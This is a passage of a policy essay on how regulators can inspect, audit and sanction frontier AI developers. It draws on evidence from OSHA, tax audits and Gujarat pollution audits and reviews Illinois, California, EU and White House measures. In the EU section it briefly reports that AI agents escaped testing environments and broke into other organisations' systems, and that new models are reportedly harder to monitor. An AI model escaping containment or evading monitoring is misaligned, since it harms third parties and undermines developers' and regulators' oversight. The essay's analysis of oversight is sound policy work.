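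The same could easily happen in AI. If one examiner writes up every missing signature and another writes up only serious gaps, a record of past findings will make the first examiner's developers look worse. A regulator can reduce this bias by rotating examiners and having two of them grade a few of the same files.

### What good targeting gains

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). For years it focused on sites with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. It chose some of these sites at random for inspection, which let researchers compare them with similar sites it did not inspect.

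*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied this program and found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. It then used machine learning to work out which sites OSHA should have visited. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the sites where a visit would prevent the most, and would have done nearly as well by simply choosing the sites likely to have the most injuries.

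The second rule is much easier to apply, because predicting where harm will occur takes less evidence than predicting where an inspection will reduce it. Both estimates are based on how firms behaved under OSHA's actual program, so they don't account for what firms might do to stay off the list once they knew how a new rule worked.

Tax audits also differ greatly in how much revenue they raise. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, William Boning and colleagues (2023) estimated that an additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Much of this revenue comes after the audit, because people who have been audited pay more tax in later years. A rich taxpayer's error can be worth more simply because the sums are larger. Similarly, a lapse at the developer with the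 most capable AI model could do the most harm, even if that developer is no less honest than the others.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) compared targeted inspections with random ones in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. For half of 960 industrial plants, they roughly doubled the number of inspections and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better than the others.

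The random visits had found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, and the regulator mostly kept its heavy penalties for extreme polluters. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

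The Gujarat study is the best evidence against relying on random inspections, but it may not carry over to AI. Inspectors in Gujarat had a rough idea of which plants were dirty, and dirty plants are hard to disguise. When an AI developer skips safety tests, outsiders see nothing. Even in Gujarat the regulator's information was poor, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

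### How scores go wrong

A score for choosing whom to inspect depends on what its designers count as success. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers.

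The researchers traced the gap partly to the goal used to select returns. Choosing returns so that few audits end without a correction, or so that audits catch wrongly claimed credits, increased the share of Black taxpayers among those audited. Choosing the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake if it scored developers on how many faults an inspection is likely to find. Missing paperwork is easy to find and most common at small companies without a compliance department, so inspectors would spend their time at those companies. A large developer with perfect paperwork and a dangerous model would get less attention.

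A score is also flawed when an agency builds it only from inspections that it chose itself. Suppose a regulator believes that small developers are the problem, inspects nobody else, and finds violations in one visit out of five. After ten years, every violation on its books is at a small developer, and a score built from those records will direct inspectors to small developers. If large developers had violations just as often, the regulator could not tell from its data.

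Companies also adapt to the score. OSHA's plan picked out workplaces whose self-reported rate of injury cases passed a cut-off (Li and Singleton, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, 2017). A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, describes two problems with this method. It sent inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that turned out to comply fully, and it missed real offenders whose rates looked low because they reported inaccurately or had not yet hurt anyone.

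### Keeping some inspections for chance

Random inspections remedy both the blind spots in the data and the gaming. Peter Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, designed a way to use the same audits to raise revenue and to estimate cheating in the whole population (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2023). The method sorts returns by predicted underpayment and picks audits at random, giving riskier returns better odds but every return some chance. For the estimate, analysts weight each audit by how unlikely it was, so a return with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 returns. In tests on IRS data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as methods that aimed only at revenue, and it still gave an unbiased estimate of total unpaid tax.

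That estimate is of little use with twelve developers, but the lottery's effect on a developer that hides the signs of a violation still matters. Suppose 20% of honest developers show a clue, such as a late safety report, by accident. The regulator can do four audits. It assigns some by lottery and the rest to developers showing the clue, and it assigns any left over at random. Audits detect a violation 60% of the time and the penalty is $300 million, as before.

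| Audits by lottery | Audits by clue | Catch probability if the violator shows the clue 60% of the time | Catch probability if it never shows the clue | Expected loss if it never shows the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 39% | 11% | $32 million |
| 2 | 2 | 34% | 13% | $39 million |
| 3 | 1 | 28% | 16% | $48 million |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 20% | $60 million |

Targeting nearly doubles the chance of catching a violator that cannot control the clue. But if the violator can avoid the clue by filing on time, targeting halves the chance of catching it, and its expected loss falls below the $50 million it gains by cheating. Of the four plans, only the full lottery deters a violator that never shows the clue. The regulator should therefore make enough random checks to deter such a violator, and add targeted inspections on top. It can afford this if the random checks are cheap spot checks on test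 logs and it saves the expensive full examinations for suspicious cases.

Developers can also cluster just inside the limit set by a clear rule. If a safety framework requires extra safeguards when a model scores 50 on a dangerous-capability test, many models may score 48. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates a regulator with this problem. Each simulated market has 80 firms that learn from experience which conduct pays and copy profitable rivals. When the regulator makes its legal limit precise enough for a computer to check, the share of firms just inside the limit rises from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rises from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale.

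With the same audit budget, the simulated regulator then varies at random how close to the limit a firm can go before it attracts an audit, and also reviews firms when there are signs of actual harm. Harm falls to 0.177. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the reviews. Harm is 0.179 with the reviews alone, but goes back up to 0.197 with the random margin alone. Raising the chance of an audit from 12% to 16% without either feature leaves harm at 0.196.

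Even under the best design, four in five firms still use strategies close to the edge. The firms are invented, and He presents the results as a mechanism, not a forecast. The finding is harder to apply to AI because checks on harm work only when harm is visible early. A one-time catastrophe gives no such warning, so an AI regulator would need a substitute, such as outside tests of how a released model behaves.

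### Which clues to trust about an AI developer

The clues available about AI developers vary widely in what they say about honesty.

| Clue | What it mostly reflects | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| An outside record contradicts a declaration | Dishonesty or serious carelessness | Written questions, then an examination of that claim |
| An outsider reports an incident that the developer did not | Weak monitoring or concealment | Ask when the developer knew, and check its logs |
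| An employee's tip | Sometimes dishonesty, sometimes a mistake | Questions that do not identify the employee |
| A late or thin report | Usually lack of staff, occasionally concealment | A short deadline, then an inspection if the gap remains |
| Many incidents that the developer reported itself | Size, heavy use and candour | Compare with what outsiders have found |
| Refusal to sign a voluntary code | Legal caution or open disagreement | Ask for the same information formally |
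| A very capable or widely used model | The possible harm, not honesty | More frequent routine checks |

The number of incidents a developer reports is the clue most likely to mislead a regulator about whom to inspect. Suppose developer A has ten incidents in a year, notices nine and reports all nine. Developer B has 30, notices six and reports all six. A regulator that inspects whoever reports the most will inspect A, which is both safer and better at monitoring its models. A could then avoid the next inspection by monitoring less.

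The regulator can correct for this by checking each company's logs against incidents discovered in some other way. Suppose customers and security firms independently notice five incidents at each company. A's logs would probably already contain four or five of them, and B's only one. The fraction already logged is a rough measure of how many of its own incidents a company detects, and a low fraction is a good reason to inspect. Using this measure also gives developers a reason to monitor more closely. With so few incidents the measure will be noisy, and both companies may miss the same well-hidden ones.

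Late or thin reports are weak clues about which developers to inspect because developers control their own reports, just as employers controlled the injury rates they reported to OSHA. A strategic developer with good lawyers will file a full report on time. Missing reports still deserve a quick response, because an honest but overstretched company may need help and because other developers will conclude that nobody reads the reports if missing ones are ignored.

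Capability and size are good reasons to inspect a company more often, as long as the regulator says so openly. Inspecting the leading developer because its model could do the most damage does not imply wrongdoing, but an inspection based on suspicion can hurt a company's reputation even when inspectors find nothing. If the regulator always mixes routine, random and suspicion-based visits and never discloses the type of each visit, outsiders cannot tell which ones were based on suspicion.

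Statistical scores also raise a fairness problem. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) acknowledge in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that the "black box" nature of many prediction algorithms raises concerns about transparency. A regulator of twelve developers can avoid most of this problem by using a short list of clues and recording, before each inspection, which clue prompted it. A court or an inspector general can later check the reasons.

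### The EU's inquiries after the summer's incidents

The first AI inquiries prompted by incidents began after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The officials are better placed to know, but they also had a reason to look well informed.

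OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

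On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies (The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents, as Bertuzzi noted in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. Others argue, according to The Next Web, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but an agent's accidental escape is not a planned test.

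It is also unclear whether the models involved were already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of them as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If the exemption does apply, the clearest warnings about a model will often come from a stage of development that the Commission can ask about but cannot punish.

The Commission had good reason to question these two companies, whose agents had attacked real organisations. But both had described the incidents publicly, and a competitor that missed its agents' escapes, or kept quiet about them, has received no such questions. The Commission's first requests, to providers of the most advanced models around the world, did ask whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. It would be a small addition to ask all of them how many escapes they had recorded, how they found each one and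 how long they took to report it. Every provider would then face the same risk of a fine for a false answer, and questions about escapes would no longer go only to the two companies that disclosed theirs.

Willingness to cooperate is another clue that regulators should treat with caution. KFGO, an American radio station, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while a spokesman said that talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that stage. Both companies are now answering the same questions. A company risks little by offering access until someone uses it, so the regulator should accept the offer, test the model and judge the company on the results.

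### How many inspectors the EU has

When the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan. The Commission counted over 40 in the AI Office's safety unit, a small difference that may come from the date or from who counts as staff. The safety unit and the unit that handles regulation and compliance had 71 staff together, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

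This is generous staffing by the standards of food inspection. The FDA's 432 investigators cover about 200,000 plants at home and abroad, or about 460 each, while the EU's unit has roughly one person for each of the 30-odd companies that received its first letters. But a routine food inspection takes a few days, and examining a frontier developer could take months. If an examination occupies six people for four months and half of the unit's 36 staff are free for such work, the unit could complete nine a year. Two large investigations, with company lawyers contesting them and new incidents arriving, could easily use up most of that capacity.

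Money alone may not solve the staffing problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It also notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to examine frontier models.

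The Commission can get more done with its small staff by interviewing people at the companies it investigates, a power that McNeil (2026) describes in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Interviewing the five people who ran a set of tests takes a few days, and five consistent accounts are much harder to invent than one report. As a more lasting improvement, an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results. The signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. With that capacity, the unit could choose its targets based on contradictions it had found itself, instead of waiting for an incident to make the news.

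## Choosing and controlling outside auditors

The European Commission's evaluators can fully examine only a fraction of the companies they oversee each year. A government short of inspectors can instead require developers to hire outside auditors, independent private bodies that examine a developer and report on it. Illinois will require this from 2028, California is setting up a register of auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. In all three arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Companies in other industries have chosen and paid their own auditors for decades, and some of those audits were worthless.

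### Why governments delegate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for private auditors because few governments can recruit enough specialists or change their methods as fast as the models change. Private audits would also keep oversight from being concentrated in governments, which already regulate AI, enforce the rules and run national security policy. Governments would still set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones. Several of the paper's nearly 50 contributors work for organizations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from an audit requirement. The point about recruitment is still sound, since the EU's AI Office offers a fraction of what leading AI companies pay.

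Delegation also saves public money, because developers pay for the audits. But an auditor that reports a serious fault may lose next year's contract and its access to the models, which most testers have only with the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings against letting audit firms depend on a few large clients.

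A developer's freedom to choose its auditor is as dangerous as the payment. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit the twelfth developer, and their chances of noticing its skipped tests are 10%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 70%. If a violator loses $300 million once an auditor reports it, the developer's expected loss from hiring the weakest firm is $30 million, less than the $50 million it gains by skipping the tests. If a lottery picked the firm, the average chance of detection would be 50% and the expected loss $150 million. Hiring a weak firm would not expose the violator, because some honest developers would hire the same firm for its low price.

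### Two food companies with excellent ratings

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and paste for other manufacturers, including Kellogg, at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. Kellogg wanted an independent audit, so Peanut Corporation hired the American Institute of Baking. Its auditor inspected the plant in March 2008 and rated it "superior". According to a New York Times investigation a year later, the plant's staff knew he was coming and he had less than a day for the inspection. He was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, and the audit did not require him to test for it.

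People began to fall ill in September 2008. By the following spring, health authorities had counted 714 cases of salmonella in 46 states and linked the infection to nine deaths. Federal inspectors who entered the plant in January 2009 found mold and cockroaches. The FDA used a formal legal demand to obtain company records, which showed that the company's own tests had detected salmonella twelve times in 2007 and 2008 and that it had shipped the products anyway. Manufacturers recalled more than 3,900 products, and in 2015 a federal court sentenced the company's president to 28 years in prison.

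Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same supplier's Blakely plant in 2002 and its Texas plant in 2006, and both times it decided not to buy. Those auditors worked for a customer that would suffer from a mistake, whereas the Institute's auditor worked for a firm that wanted a good grade. The comparison is only suggestive, because the visits were years apart.

Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, hired the audit company PrimusLabs, which subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011 the subcontractor's auditor spent about four hours at the farm, scored it at 96% and rated it "superior". Six days later the first victim of a listeria outbreak fell ill. The outbreak sickened 147 people in 28 states, and 33 of them died.

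That season the farm had installed a second-hand machine designed for potatoes and had stopped adding disinfectant to the water used to wash its melons. The auditor wrote on the first page of his report that the wash water contained no disinfectant, but the farm still scored 96%. Investigators for a U.S. House committee later pointed out that the audit did not hold farms to the FDA's non-binding guidance.

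The two audits failed for different reasons. The peanut company was strategic, and a one-day visit announced in advance was unlikely to expose records it wanted to hide. The farm was closer to careless, and its auditor saw the fault but used a form that gave the fault almost no weight. Neither case proves that payment influenced the rating, since a poorly prepared auditor with a bad form might have been just as generous to a plant that paid nothing.

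### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in Gujarat directly tested the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. The state requires many factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

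About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

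The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

### What AI regulators could copy

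An AI regulator could easily copy random assignment by accrediting a handful of firms and drawing one for each developer every year or two. Few firms know enough about biology, security and model behavior to do a whole audit, but the firm drawn could hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. Developers will object that a lottery might give their secrets to a firm that also audits a rival. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, and the regulator could let each developer reject one firm a year if it gives its reason in writing.

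With so few developers to audit, auditing firms could depend too heavily on each client's fees, and a central pool would solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, an audit firm's independence is in doubt when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm with equal fees from each client needs seven clients to stay under 15%, so twelve developers are not enough for two such firms. If every developer paid into a fund and the regulator paid the auditors, no developer would control any firm's income. Illinois could collect the money along with its existing fees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, quotes a similar proposal from Anthropic for government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of any one developer.

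Rechecking audits is expensive, but a regulator can do less of it if it assigns auditors at random. Suppose that a false clean report keeps a client worth $2 million to the audit firm. A second team would expose the false report 60% of the time, and the firm would then lose its accreditation, worth $10 million. The regulator would have to recheck about four audits in twelve to make lying unprofitable. If a lottery assigns the auditors, pleasing a client brings no future work, and the firm gains only the money it saves by doing a superficial audit, say $500,000. Rechecking about one audit in twelve would then be enough.

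Rechecks would be harder to interpret in AI than in Gujarat. Two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing a model for deceptive tendencies may honestly disagree. The regulator should therefore penalize auditors only for getting facts wrong, such as whether all 40 reported tests ran and whether they examined the model on sale. It also needs penalties for developers. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant if a truthful audit showed it was polluting too much, but the fines in American state laws are too small to threaten a large developer.

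### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Developers may follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

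The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate text from May, sets conditions for outside audits, and the signed law kept its main audit provisions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read these versions on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

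The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

These rules on access and publication are stronger than those in any other American AI law, but the developer still chooses the auditor. It can replace a strict firm with a lenient one the next year without explaining why. The Senate text does not clearly stop an auditor from also selling the developer compliance advice, unless a court treats a consulting contract as a financial interest. No official rechecks the auditor's work, and the developer redacts the report before the state sees it. An auditor who finds false test records would have to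 describe them in the report, but would not have to report them directly to the Attorney General.

### California's two laws

California's legislators have repeatedly proposed audit requirements and then removed them. An early version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit, with the results sent to the Attorney General. As of July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had found no enacted California bill that required independent audits of AI. The state has instead started to regulate the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September.

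CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must be registered. Auditors may not evaluate their own work for a client. A person who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months may not audit it, and an auditor may not look for a job there during the audit. The state can investigate complaints and remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

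An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can now accept a job with the developer days after signing a favorable report. The report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the state. Registration is also weak evidence of an auditor's quality, because firms describe their own methods and certificates, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

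The second law is more ambitious but less defined. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Working groups will help to identify the standards. Under the first version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law omits this presumption, which would have given a strategic developer a strong incentive to seek a lenient certifier.

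### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of AI companies announced voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

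The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors might check. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with any firm for any amount of work.

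Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the accord required accreditation. Her description of the gap is accurate, but accreditation alone would not close it, since the American Institute of Baking was an established firm when it rated the peanut plant.

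| | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois, from 2028 | California's register, from 2029 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | A lottery | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor | Technicians who repeat a random sample of measurements | Nobody | The state, mainly after a complaint | Nobody |
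| Who gets the report | The regulator | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The developer | The accord sets no rule for regulators or the public |

### What an audit can establish

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

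| Level | Typical length | What the auditors assume | What they can still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical | Secret training runs, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
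| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Well-studied encryption methods are sound | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. The paper's first examples include a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. At AAL-2, auditors also rerun a sample of the company's tests, inspect computing records, switch off safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced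 companies.

An AAL-1 auditor who takes the twelfth developer's summary at face value will pass it. An AAL-2 auditor who spot-checks the raw logs will almost certainly notice the skipped tests, unless the developer has forged the missing logs. AAL-2 is therefore a good check on careless developers and on strategic ones who are clumsy. A clean AAL-2 report shows that a company is competent and organized, but it is much weaker evidence that the company is honest, so the regulator should keep including companies that pass in its random draws and following up tips about them.

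AAL-3 auditors can examine anything in the company, follow major decisions as they happen and watch its computing continuously. At this level the paper also requires someone other than the developer to pay them. They would catch most concealment, but they rely on a monitoring system that a determined company could tamper with. To rule out deception, auditors have to know that no relevant evidence is missing, and something as small as carrying a model out of a data center on a USB stick can defeat them. AAL-4 auditors would therefore test the monitoring too, using logs that reveal tampering, checks of the chips themselves, surprise visits and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. Several separately chosen teams would repeat the work. The paper calls AAL-4 infeasible at present, so no audit available to a developer in 2026 could rule out a well-planned fraud.

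At the lower levels of assurance, an accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers have many models at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and they often change the settings of released models. A favorable report on the best-known model may therefore miss a more dangerous one in the laboratory. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered them. Illinois avoids part of this problem because its audits cover the developer's compliance as a whole, including its rules for models used internally, but it sets no level of assurance. Two auditors could both certify that a developer has "substantially complied", one after three weeks of reading and the other after six months of tests.

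### Too few auditors, no standards, empty checklists

Business groups that opposed AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". They represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but they are right that auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier models. Many other experts hold shares in the companies they would have to audit.

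The shortage of auditors is less discouraging for a small industry. If each audit took ten specialists six months, auditing all twelve developers every year would take 60 full-time specialists. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to train academic researchers and borrow staff from security and accounting firms. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other shareholders work on the audit if they disclose their holdings. Illinois's start date also gives firms time to hire, and they are more likely to do so once a law guarantees the work. The shortage is a stronger argument against requiring AAL-3 audits of every developer than against yearly audits at a lower level.

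The lack of standards is a more serious difficulty. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues say the field has no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was any good. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations formed in December 2025, has published a first standard on access, independence and disclosure. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could repeat a sample of audits, as the technicians did in Gujarat, and withdraw accreditation from bad firms.

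The business groups themselves asked for something close to this, with auditors bound by standards, required to hold professional certificates and facing consequences for misconduct. California's two laws partly meet that request, although the register starts a year after Illinois's audits do.

Standards can lead auditors to follow a form and stop thinking, as happened in the cantaloupe audit that gave a score of 96%. Official standards also usually take years to write, while models change within months. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals in the standards but let auditors choose their methods and widen their inquiry when they find something suspicious. Too much freedom, however, helps a developer that is looking for a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random would greatly reduce this danger, making it safer to give them the discretion that good audits need. Some faults, such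 as reporting a test that was never run, should fail a developer whatever its other marks, and the audit report should state them on its first page.

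## Responding to what is found

Suppose a spot check finds that the twelfth developer ran only 20 of the 40 tests it reported. The regulator now knows that the report was false, but not why. Perhaps the engineer in charge left halfway through and a colleague copied the list of planned tests into the report, or perhaps the chief executive told the staff to stop. The regulator will learn a good deal about which of these happened from how the developer responds to a small demand.

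### What a developer does after a finding

The regulator could give the company 30 days to run the missing tests in front of an outside observer. A careless developer will usually comply, because it didn't skip the tests on purpose. A strategic developer has more to lose, because the tests take staff away from its next release and a bad result could force it to withdraw a model that already has customers. It may stall, dispute the wording of the rule or send only part of what the regulator asked for.

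Suppose three in four developers with a gap like this are careless and one in four is strategic. If 90% of the careless ones and 40% of the strategic ones meet the deadline, a developer that misses it has a 67% chance of being strategic, up from 25%. A developer that meets it still has a 13% chance of being strategic, since a strategic developer can pass as careless by obeying promptly. The regulator should keep a record of how each finding was resolved, so it can recognize a company that apologizes, fixes the fault and has another one the next year.

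### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known scheme for graduated responses comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed executives and followed inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that the same business person could be out for money one day and want to do the right thing on another. Firms out for money exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes insults well-meaning firms and spends its time in court. The book therefore advises regulators to start with persuasion, get tougher when a firm does not cooperate, and forgive it once it does.

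The book draws these responses as a pyramid because most cases should end at the base. Its example for workplace safety or nursing homes has six levels, and an AI regulator could use five.

| Rung for an AI regulator | Rung in the 1992 example | What the regulator does | When it moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Persuasion | Asks why 20 tests are missing and requests the raw logs | The answer is late, or the logs contradict it |
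| Warning | Warning letter | Names the rule, the deadline and the next step | The gap is still there after 30 days |
| Order to fix | None | Requires the tests, with an observer, before any further release | The developer ignores the order or repeats the fault |
| Fine | Civil fine, then criminal prosecution | Takes back the gain and adds a penalty | The developer pays and carries on |
| Restriction | Suspension, then loss of the license | Limits a feature, then new sales, then the whole model | |

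Each rung makes the one below it more effective. Without the threat of escalation, even a firm that expected to comply eventually would gain by dragging out talks with the regulator. The intermediate rungs are important too, because a television station knows that a regulator whose only sanction is taking it off the air will almost never use it.

Starting mildly also helps inspectors get information. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety directors at coal mines who took the inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed out the files that proved it. They did this for inspectors who came as friendly persuaders but said little to tough law enforcers. Safety teams at AI companies may likewise be more willing to confide in a friendly inspector.

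The European Commission has powers at every level of this pyramid. The American state AI laws rely mainly on a fine that is too small to worry a large developer, so they have almost no powers at the top levels. Industry bodies cannot supply those powers either. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Designing Smart Regulation* describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body run by American nuclear companies that became one of the most effective self-regulators anywhere after the Three Mile Island accident. It used education, peer pressure and shaming, but some operators did not respond, and after five frustrating years it turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The White House accord of 2026 has no regulator with that kind of authority behind it.

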